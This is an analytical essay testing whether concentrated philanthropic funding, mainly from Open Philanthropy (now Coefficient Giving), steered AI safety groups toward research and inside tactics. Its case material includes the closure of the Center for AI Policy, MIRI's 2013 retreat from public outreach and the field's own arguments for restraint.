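# Testing whether philanthropic funding moderated AI safety groups

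## The channeling hypothesis and the funding of AI safety groups

The channeling hypothesis is the claim, from the sociology of social movements, that money from outside a movement, especially from foundations, steers the movement toward moderate and professional tactics. This could happen in two ways. Funders may choose groups that are already moderate, so those groups grow while more confrontational ones stay small, close or never start (a selection effect). Or a group may change its conduct because of a grant it has, hopes for or fears losing (a within-group effect).

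Sociologists developed the channeling hypothesis in studying the American civil rights movement. It is also relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. One funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), has supplied most of the field's philanthropic money. Most of the field's groups have done research and quiet policy work, and few have organized protests or public campaigns.

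### Where the hypothesis comes from

In the 1970s sociologists disagreed about how money and organization affect protest. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organizations accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. These organizations had paid staff and relied on grants or on members who gave money but did not otherwise take part. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, and that formal organizations curb it.

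J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert took up both arguments in "Channeling Black Insurgency", a 1986 article in the *American Sociological Review*. They combined newspaper data on the Black movement's protests with data on grants to civil rights organizations to test whether outside money had helped start the movement and whether it had then co-opted or channeled it. Lecture slides from a University of Wisconsin–Madison sociology course, *Organizational Issues* (2014), summarize their findings. Protest came before the money. Grants went mainly to the more moderate organizations, especially as protest continued past the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that funding had "channeled" organizations in more moderate directions. But they also found that some grants went to groups known for militancy, apparently to support them, and they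 found little sign that money had distracted the movement from its "Black power" agenda.

Channeling is a weaker claim than co-optation. Co-optation means that elites paid a movement in order to neutralize it, and usually that the activists gave up their aims in return. Channeling requires neither. Clément (2017), in *State Funding for Human Rights Activism*, describes it as steering activism into more structured and less militant forms, as opposed to co-opting it. A foundation officer who sympathizes with a movement could cause channeling unintentionally, just by preferring applicants with audited accounts and a paid director.

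The Ford Foundation openly preferred moderate civil rights groups in the late 1960s. It funded dozens of groups with several approaches, but according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, by far its largest grants went to the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). One of its program officers described the policy as favoring "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street". This preference is not evidence that Ford planned to break the militants.

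In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argues that the Garland Fund, a foundation of the 1920s and 1930s, redirected the NAACP's agenda from lynching and mob violence to segregated schooling. She read the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, labor, education and voting. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no other likely large donor for its work against lynching. The Garland Fund then gave the NAACP its largest donation yet, on the condition that it be used for a campaign on education. A joint committee, on which the fund had outsize influence, oversaw how the NAACP used the grant. Francis calls this process "movement capture" and expects it to be most likely when an organization is young or financially unstable and funders are scarce.

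Francis's case concerns goals, whereas the channeling hypothesis mainly concerns tactics, but her method is still relevant. A list of grants can show directly that funders preferred moderates. Showing that a grant made a particular group more moderate requires evidence from inside the group, such as minutes and letters, or at least a record of its conduct before and after the grant. Later quantitative work has mostly documented funders' preference for moderates. For example, *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) found that American foundations favored environmental groups that avoided protest.

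A movement's tactics can also affect its funding. Herbert Haines studied the income of Black organizations and concluded in 1984 that militancy by radicals had increased the funding of moderates. If he was right, a movement's moderate groups may receive more money because its radical groups are active, and a researcher who looked only at the moderates and their funding would miss this effect.

### Inside and outside tactics

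Inside tactics work through existing institutions and include technical research, policy papers, private briefings and placing staff in government or companies. FAR.AI, for example, is a nonprofit that does technical research on the safety of advanced AI systems. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced that it had obtained commitments of over $30 million during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others to expand its research and its work to build the field.

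Outside tactics put pressure on institutions through public campaigns, protest, criticism of named companies, calls for a halt and grassroots lobbying. The best-known example in AI safety is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

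Some actions fit neither description well. Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was as public as the letter, but it criticized no company and asked for no particular law, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. A test of whether funding moderated these groups therefore has to consider the strength of a group's demands as well as the kind of action it takes.

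Moderation here means a fall in the share of outside tactics, or in the strength of public demands, compared with what would have happened without the funding. That comparison is hard to make. A laboratory that publishes ten papers a year and has never held a protest has not moderated if its founders only ever wanted to write papers.

### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving investigates causes and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Berger (2025) called Good Ventures "our main funder". Siméon Campos, who founded the safety group SaferAI, and the political scientist Daniel Schiff trace the funding's history in a book chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They write that Open Philanthropy began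 its program on AI risk in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky, quickly became the field's main grantmaker, and had made $330 million in grants by 2023. The money paid for courses, fellowships, conferences, academic research and many new organizations. In their judgment, it allowed Open Philanthropy "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

The sums have since risen steeply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

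Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are distinct and have become more so. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes the organization's change of name to its shift toward serving many donors, and reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. In an October 2025 appeal for new funders, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organizations. By then, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks.

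The next best-known source is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the fund's "S-process", several recommenders each state how much they value further dollars to each applicant, and software turns their answers into a proposed allocation. This gives more people a say than leaving the decision to a single program officer, although the money still comes from very few people. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, uses the same process. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running overview of grantmakers, it began in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and plans four rounds a year. Moskovitz's money therefore now reaches applicants by at least one route besides Coefficient Giving.

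The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a large amount of cryptocurrency in 2021. Because it is independent of Good Ventures, it is an important case for comparing groups with different funders.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds. According to *Longview Philanthropy*, a page on the machine-compiled reference site Longterm Wiki, the organization has directed more than $89 million to work on AI risk, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving. If this is correct, a group that counts Longview and Coefficient Giving as separate funders is less diversified than its accounts suggest.

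Small donors give directly, through pooled funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or through Manifund, a website where donors can back individual projects. Modest gifts may cover most of the budget of a volunteer protest group with few paid staff, but they would be a very small share of a large research laboratory's budget.

### How concentrated the money is

In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, a writer on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time), estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures. He counted money by its original source and excluded government funding and AI companies' own spending on safety. His estimate predates most of the recent growth.

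The second estimate comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the field. Her October 2026 map assigns Coefficient Giving about $2.03 billion of a $2.88 billion total, or roughly 70%. The map combines past grants with projected spending, which makes it a poor guide to past influence, since a grant projected for 2027 cannot explain what a group chose to do in 2023. It also credits money to the organization that directs it, so Coefficient Giving's share includes other donors' money that it directs. The two percentages measure different quantities, so the difference between them does not show that concentration rose.

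Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in support of a quite different argument, that wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. An earlier version of her count had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On this account the money produced agitation for strict regulation and moratoriums, whereas the channeling hypothesis predicts roughly the reverse. Both camps can point to the same donors, which suggests that little can be learned from a funding total alone.

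The field's total also does not show how far any one group depends on its largest funder. Suppose a funder supplies $60 million of a field's $100 million, all of it to three large laboratories. Concentration is then 60%, but every other group has a funding dependence of zero on that funder. The funder's preferences could still affect those groups, because they may hold back in the hope of a first grant, but they would have no existing grant to lose.

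### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of the main funders have also invested in companies that safety groups might want to criticize. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, according to the company's announcement. Moskovitz also took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences supports FAR.AI. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Longterm Wiki, so even a small stake from 2021 would be worth a great deal if its owner had kept it. Future funding may depend on the company even more. An estimate on Longterm Wiki puts the Anthropic wealth that will become available to donors close to effective altruism at between $27 billion and $76 billion, though this figure is speculative and rests partly on the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their holdings.

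Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI began in 2017, when it granted the company, then a nonprofit, $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board. The grant announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. Both siblings later helped found Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute within the field about the grant. Critics hold that it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over its attention to safety. Musk, the Future of Life Institute's early donor, was also one of OpenAI's founding backers.

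An investor in Anthropic has an obvious reason to dislike a campaign against the company, but what is known of Tallinn's giving does not clearly show whether he has acted on it. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board and the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including the ratings. The article criticizes this arrangement and the lack of a published conflict-of-interest policy, but it also cites three downgrades as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly.

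### What the coincidence leaves open

For about a decade, AI safety funding has been concentrated and groups in the field have mostly used inside tactics. One would expect this pattern whether or not the funder had moderated the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's first organizations, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, more than ten years before Open Philanthropy's program began, and from early on its staff treated the danger as a technical problem for researchers to solve. People who believed that would have chosen research over marches even without grants, and donors who shared the belief would have funded the research. Such a shared belief is a confounder because it affects both who gets money and which tactics groups use, so its effects can be mistaken for an effect of funding.

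The timing of events in 2023 is also hard to interpret. After ChatGPT's release made AI a public issue, Open Philanthropy rapidly expanded its grants for policy work, and a growing part of the movement took up public activism, including calls for a pause. Grants may have encouraged some of that activism or held some of it back, or the funder and the activists may both have been responding to the same news.

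## The case that funders moderated AI safety tactics

Those who argue most strongly that donors have held AI safety back are people who tried to raise money for lobbying. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that pressed Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems and closed in 2025 for lack of money. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of posts he published as the money ran out, he argues that safety depends on law because AI companies are racing each other and will not restrain themselves. Someone has to draft policy ideas as bills and explain them repeatedly to legislators, he says, but AI safety donors mostly pay for more ideas. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor among a thousand carpenters is very useful, but a surveyor working with a single carpenter would do better to help with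 the carpentry.

He thinks most grantmakers came from research, find it easier to appreciate, and judge applications so informally that nothing corrects for their taste, but he does not accuse them of bad faith. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, gives another reason in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), and argues that funders with a researcher's instincts prize novelty. They therefore tend to see a second group with the same message as redundant, even though politicians are persuaded when several people independently bring them the same message. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and its head admits to having a stake in the argument.

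This is a complaint about too little advocacy, which is not quite the channeling hypothesis. Advocacy can be an inside tactic, as when a lobbyist briefs congressional staff in private. The complaint is about moderation only if funders also passed over groups because of their public demands or campaigning, or led groups to tone these down.

### Four ways money could moderate the field

Funders may select moderate groups. If they do, they will reject confrontational applicants more often than equally competent moderate ones, or give them less money.

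Groups may moderate their tactics to keep a grant. If so, individual groups should become more moderate after their first grant or as a renewal approaches, and the change should be largest in groups that get most of their income from one funder. A group whose main funder leaves should become bolder, if it survives.

Applicants and founders may moderate their plans to suit funders before they apply. Grant records would then contain very little evidence of this influence, because few people would submit radical proposals for funders to refuse, and grantees would have made their changes before receiving a grant. A researcher would have to look for early drafts of proposals, abandoned plans, and new kinds of group that appeared soon after a funder announced an interest in them.

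Groups that do not adjust their tactics to suit funders may close. If so, confrontational groups should close more often after a funding refusal than moderate groups with similar budgets and management. A survey of active groups would miss this evidence because it would leave out those that closed.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy. A participant in the same discussion wrote that people considering a move into such work need to know whether the "800-pound gorilla funder" is closed to them. Muehlhauser thought the restriction should not affect people's plans much, because his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other funders. The restriction gave founders a reason to study the main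 funder's preferences, but it concerned political leaning, not militancy, and does not show that anyone gave up a protest or a public campaign. Better evidence of that would have to come from applicants' own accounts.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It was a 501(c)(4), an American nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for permits, monitoring of AI hardware, new liability rules and a federal agency with emergency powers. The revised bill (Center for AI Policy, 2025) exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Larger developers would have needed independent auditors to certify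 that they had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would have reviewed the audits and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

No federal law required anything like this, but CAIP stopped short of calling for a pause in AI development. In his May 2025 appeal for money, Green-Lowe said that when CAIP's staff raised a ban or a pause with congressional staffers, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about mandatory audits, they were invited back. He also described the 2025 bill as friendlier to Republicans than the 2024 version because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. By his account, CAIP moderated its demands to suit Congress. A researcher who noticed only that the bill became milder while CAIP was seeking grants could easily attribute the change to the funders by mistake.

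By the time of the appeal, CAIP's staff had met with congressional offices 406 times and held 20 events, and news outlets had quoted or featured the group 46 times. Three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, none of which passed. In February 2025 CAIP brought 14 university groups to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and it was planning to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall. Most of this was inside work, though CAIP was starting to build a grassroots campaign. The group stood out more for its public demands than for its tactics.

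CAIP raised money easily in 2024. According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call, and finding good staff was harder than finding the money to pay them. CAIP grew to ten people by January 2025, at a cost of about $1.6 million a year. Then its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures (another AI safety funder) all turned it down, as did several smaller sources. By May it had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending, and it stopped work soon afterwards.

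### Why funders turned CAIP down

Green-Lowe said in his appeal that none of these funders had been able to share a specific criticism, but the rejection email from Open Philanthropy, which he later published, was a little more specific. Its staff praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record too weak. They also said CAIP did not clear their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, for which sensitivities were greater and tax rules made donors scarce. They did not object to how much regulation CAIP wanted, although a polite refusal might leave out such an objection.

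Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave Green-Lowe conflicting feedback. One, who had worked at CAIP, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. Another worried that CAIP was conflating the danger of human extinction with the ordinary unreliability of AI systems, and that it had sacrificed honesty for influence or would do so. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction. The second manager worried that CAIP was too accommodating, which is the opposite of the concern the channeling hypothesis predicts a funder would have.

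Green-Lowe later endorsed a quite different explanation. He attributed the loss of funding mostly to the departure of a co-founder, Thomas Larsen, in the spring of 2024, and to funders reading far too much into it. If that is right, the funders lost confidence in the organization for a reason that could equally have caused a research laboratory to fail.

A former CAIP research fellow conceded more in an account written after the closure, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. The fellow added that staff disagreements about strategy contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Several people who knew the funders told the fellow that CAIP's own shortcomings explained its trouble raising money more than any opposition to advocacy did. Other advocacy groups had, after all, started without visible money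 problems. The fellow had begun writing believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but withdrew that claim as too strong.

These informants are anonymous, and the fellow had little to do with fundraising. Still, someone who had just lost a job for lack of grants, and was using the closure to argue for more spending on advocacy, had no obvious motive to invent excuses for the funders, so it is reasonable to give the concessions some weight.

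The number of refusals deserves less weight than it might seem to, because a few private opinions could have produced most of them. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money, and a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that donors should be wary of any group that every major funder has passed over, because funders often know things they will not say in public. That is good advice if the funders reached their views independently, but these funders may not have.

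Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a useful comparison because it is also a 501(c)(4) working on AI policy in Washington. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post that urges donors to fund lobbying, Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million in August 2024. Green-Lowe's appeal lists ARI among the groups that specialize in milder measures, such as more money for the federal agency that writes voluntary standards. A funder that preferred modest demands would have chosen ARI. But ARI also had a larger team with more conventional policy experience, so a funder that cared only about competence might have chosen it too.

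CAIP is a poor example of donors protecting their stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn holds such stakes, and his main vehicle for giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported CAIP more than once.

CAIP's history is mainly evidence about two of the four pathways, funders' choices and closure. It provides little evidence about groups that soften their work to keep an Open Philanthropy grant, because CAIP had no such grant.

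### Who makes the grants, and how

Green-Lowe bases part of his broader case on a count of the people who evaluate AI safety grants. He looked up the staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund on LinkedIn and the funders' websites. He found one person with definite expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with slight political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with slight experience as 15% of one, for a total of five. The same method gave 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocacy expert.

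The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on the weights. Green-Lowe counted each borderline case as half a researcher and half an advocate, classed recent graduates as researchers, and did not count policy research at a Washington think tank as advocacy experience. If each borderline case counts as a full advocate and not as a researcher, the ratio falls to just over two to one. Researchers still outnumber advocates on any reasonable weighting of his figures. However, the census omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, who strongly influence where its money goes.

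It is harder to show that the grantmakers' backgrounds influenced the grants. Green-Lowe acknowledges that he cannot read grantmakers' minds. He believes he has ruled out every good reason to prefer research, so he infers that their backgrounds bias them. Someone who still thinks research is the better investment will not accept that inference. The staff and the grantees may also both have come from research because the field's founders thought of AI risk as a research problem.

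Green-Lowe also complains that funders have no formal way of scoring applications. Before CAIP, he spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges awarded a set number of points for each stated goal and published the totals. He found nothing comparable in AI safety. Open Philanthropy does publish criteria for its AI governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but it weighs them "holistically". One grantmaker defended the lack of explicit targets by saying that applicants would game them, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staffers. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

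Informal judgment leaves room for bias, but that bias could favor a charismatic campaigner as easily as a careful researcher. Green-Lowe's proposed remedy could also strengthen one of the pathways. He wants funders to publish detailed criteria so that applicants can plan their work around them. If those criteria rewarded moderation, applicants would more reliably moderate their plans before applying than if they had to guess what funders want.

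### How much advocacy there is

Critics of the funders often say that there are at least three governance researchers for every advocate and that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy.

In 2025, Green-Lowe estimated the number of researchers and advocates at American organizations that work on AI governance by sorting the people on their websites by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups and made what he called a snap judgment about who worked on AI governance. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

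Leaving out technical researchers, the large British governance institutes and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lowered the ratio. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, which raised the ratio. Counting all ten as advocates would bring it down to about 3.1. Even after he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy on the side, the ratio was nearly three to one. He has shared the list of names only privately, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats the 3.6 figure from the same count, once as a figure for American AI safety as a whole.

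The 3% figure comes from the former fellow's account of CAIP's closure, and it is much rougher. The fellow looked through funders' published grants, without fully adding them up, and estimated that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. Funders do not publish every grant and may be especially likely to omit political ones, so the fellow widened the estimate to between 1% and 15%. An unnamed person who knew the field gave 2.5% as a best guess. The fellow applied that share to total spending of about $800 million a year and got $20 million for advocacy. But the fellow's range for total spending was $400 million to $2 billion, so 2.5% could be between $10 million and $50 million. Using a broader definition of advocacy, the person who knew the field put the share at perhaps 5% to 15%.

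*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a later attempt to count grants, lists only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund appeared to have made in 2025. A commenter named five more recipients of over $1 million each, including the Center for a New American Security and the research institute GovAI. The post's author admitted that searching the database for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but replied that all five seemed to be ordinary charities, which face limits on lobbying. The count of policy grants is therefore unreliable, but the correction doesn't show that lobbying groups received more than the author thought.

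Lobbying probably does get a small share of the money, but neither number separates inside tactics from outside ones. Green-Lowe's advocates include people who work mainly in private meetings, and the 3% figure mostly covers lobbying, so it is weak evidence about protest or public campaigns. Both numbers also lack a baseline, since there could be 3.6 researchers for every advocate even if no funder had a preference.

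### When a high bar is a selection effect

The former fellow withdrew the claim that funders oppose advocacy as such, and argued more narrowly that many funders set standards for advocacy groups that very few can meet. These funders want outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of Congress or of AI safety. One reason is that clumsy lobbying can turn a safety issue into a partisan one or help to entrench a bad law, whereas failed research mostly wastes money. Some funders also worry that a weak group will use up the little time that staffers have for the subject.

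Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 research groups and 100 advocacy groups apply to a funder that scores each for quality out of ten. In each set, 40 groups score at least 6, and ten of those score at least 8. If the funder requires a 6 from research groups and an 8 from advocacy groups, it will support 40 research groups and ten advocacy groups. Thirty advocacy groups will miss out although research groups of the same quality get grants. This selection effect can change a movement's tactics even if the funder is right about the risks of lobbying.

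Now suppose the funder requires a 6 from everyone, and 40 research groups but only 15 advocacy groups reach it. Most of the funded groups are again research groups, but the funder has not treated anyone differently because of tactics. A research group with the same faults as a rejected advocacy group would also have been rejected. CAIP fits this second example if a laboratory with the same hiring mistakes and departures would also have lost its funding, but nobody has made that comparison.

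However, a uniform threshold does not guarantee equal treatment. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund score every application from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a set level, which at one point was 2.9. They have no common written criteria for the scores, so a manager who thinks advocacy is unpromising can give it a lower score, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for it.

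Open Philanthropy's email to CAIP is more direct evidence, because its staff described a special bar for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. They blamed this partly on tax rules, which would make money for such groups scarce whatever a funder thought of their tactics. But the bar may also reflect funders' views of advocacy itself. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* claimed that advocacy groups with ordinary charitable status are short of money too, because most big funders dislike advocacy about extreme risks from AI. If so, the bar would still moderate the field's tactics only to the extent that it kept out campaigners and groups with strong demands. If it mainly kept out lobbyists who meet quietly with staffers, the field would lose advocacy without becoming less confrontational.

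## The case that caution came from the community's own beliefs

The main alternative to the channeling hypothesis is that the field's caution came before the funding. On this view, people who worried about advanced AI had already decided against mass outreach, and the people who later gave out the grants came from the same small circle and agreed with them. This implies that the field would have behaved much the same with a different funder.

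This explanation depends on whether people wrote down their reasons for caution before the funding began. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in August 2015, when it gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to fund research proposals (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute*). Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists one grant with some bearing on AI governance in 2015, four in 2016 and six in 2017. These grants did not produce any reason for caution that was written down before 2015, but the date does not help much either way if the reason was first written down in 2020.

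### MIRI cuts back its outreach

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest early case. According to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its work from 2006 until early 2013 was outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. It explained that it doubted more outreach would achieve much, and that research centers at Oxford and Cambridge were now doing some, with a prestige MIRI could not match.

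The outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the decision to mid-2012, when MIRI began negotiating the sale of the Summit. It also reports that direct appeals had gone poorly. Staff had spoken about superintelligence to audiences of 15 to 40 at universities and technology companies, with little result, and had invited journalists to two events without getting a major press story. MIRI blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener has to accept before the conclusion makes sense. It had more success when it began by teaching people to reason well, so it gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

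Some supporters thought this was a mistake. In *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that MIRI's top priority should be a short, plain explanation of AI risk for a mass audience. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission. He wrote that MIRI had tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that winning five useful supporters would take 1,000 pamphlets for wells and 100,000 for AI risk. Others replied that one failed pamphlet was weak evidence.

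The reader had also pointed out that MIRI's income would almost certainly rise if more people worried about AI. If so, MIRI had a financial reason to campaign and still chose not to, more than two years before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. That is good evidence that a preference for research over mass outreach could arise without a large funder. But MIRI was mostly deciding how to use its own time. It did not say that nobody should campaign, and it was pleased that two universities were speaking to the public.

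### Future funders in the same room

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and a graduate student, Jacob Steinhardt, to argue about MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

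In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for people to grasp: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses. He could imagine AI leaders winning a $100 million project by talking about terrorism, but he was less sure that anyone could explain the need for safe AI to politicians. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying it was not that hard to get powerful people to back a warning about national security.

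Karnofsky, the future funder, was more hopeful about persuasion than the man who later became one of his harshest critics. This fits poorly with the claim that Open Philanthropy taught an outspoken movement to be quiet. However, Karnofsky wanted MIRI to start by convincing AI researchers, which is an inside tactic rather than a public campaign.

People also moved from the community into grantmaking. Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, where he works on AI policy grants. Daniel Dewey helped the Future of Life Institute run its 2015 grant round and then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. A September 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the institute with helping to win Karnofsky over to the cause. In these years, at least, the community was influencing the funder.

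### The unilateralist's curse and the fidelity model

Two theories gave people in the field more general reasons to hold back. One came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of well-meaning people who can each take some step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

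In one of their examples, the true value is −1 and people's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to the group even when they disagree. Under this principle, someone planning an alarming publicity campaign about AI would have to ask why colleagues who had the same idea had decided against it.

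Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block a good plan, because the most pessimistic person then decides. The mathematics therefore doesn't favor caution in itself, but people seem to have remembered the part that supports restraint. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later LessWrong post, observes that people in the community cite the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something risky. The working paper predates Open Philanthropy's AI grants by about two years, but the journal version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), came out after the grants had begun.

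The other theory came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that builds the effective altruism movement. Its staff member Vaughan (2017) argued in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, published that May, that movement builders should prefer channels that keep ideas intact. Such channels can carry many ideas in depth, let people respond, and suit changing one's mind. A long conversation meets all these criteria, while a political argument on Twitter meets none, partly because politics is "a very bad environment for updating", or revising one's beliefs. Vaughan gave the example of "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The press had reduced this subtle argument about careers to headlines telling young people to join Wall Street, which made the centre skeptical of the mass media.

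*Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a critique by a social media campaigner, calls the model widely referenced in effective altruism, so the model probably did discourage some publicity about AI. But the model appeared nearly two years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, and it concerned effective altruism as a whole. The unhappy experience with the press came before the model, but the model, including its warning about politics, does not show what AI safety groups believed before the money arrived.

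### The reasons people gave Katja Grace

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is the fullest record of the field's objections to confrontation. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, had spent months asking people why they did not try to slow AI down. In her experience, people worried about extinction had historically dismissed the idea, although many accepted a duty not to speed AI up.

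Grace begins with three objections from the blogger Scott Alexander. First, campaigners would mostly slow down American laboratories and the more careful companies, leaving the reckless to win the race. Second, worldwide coordination looks extremely hard. Third, agitation would betray AI researchers, many of whom are friends of the safety community and whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously inside companies. Grace also quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as enemies and Luddites.

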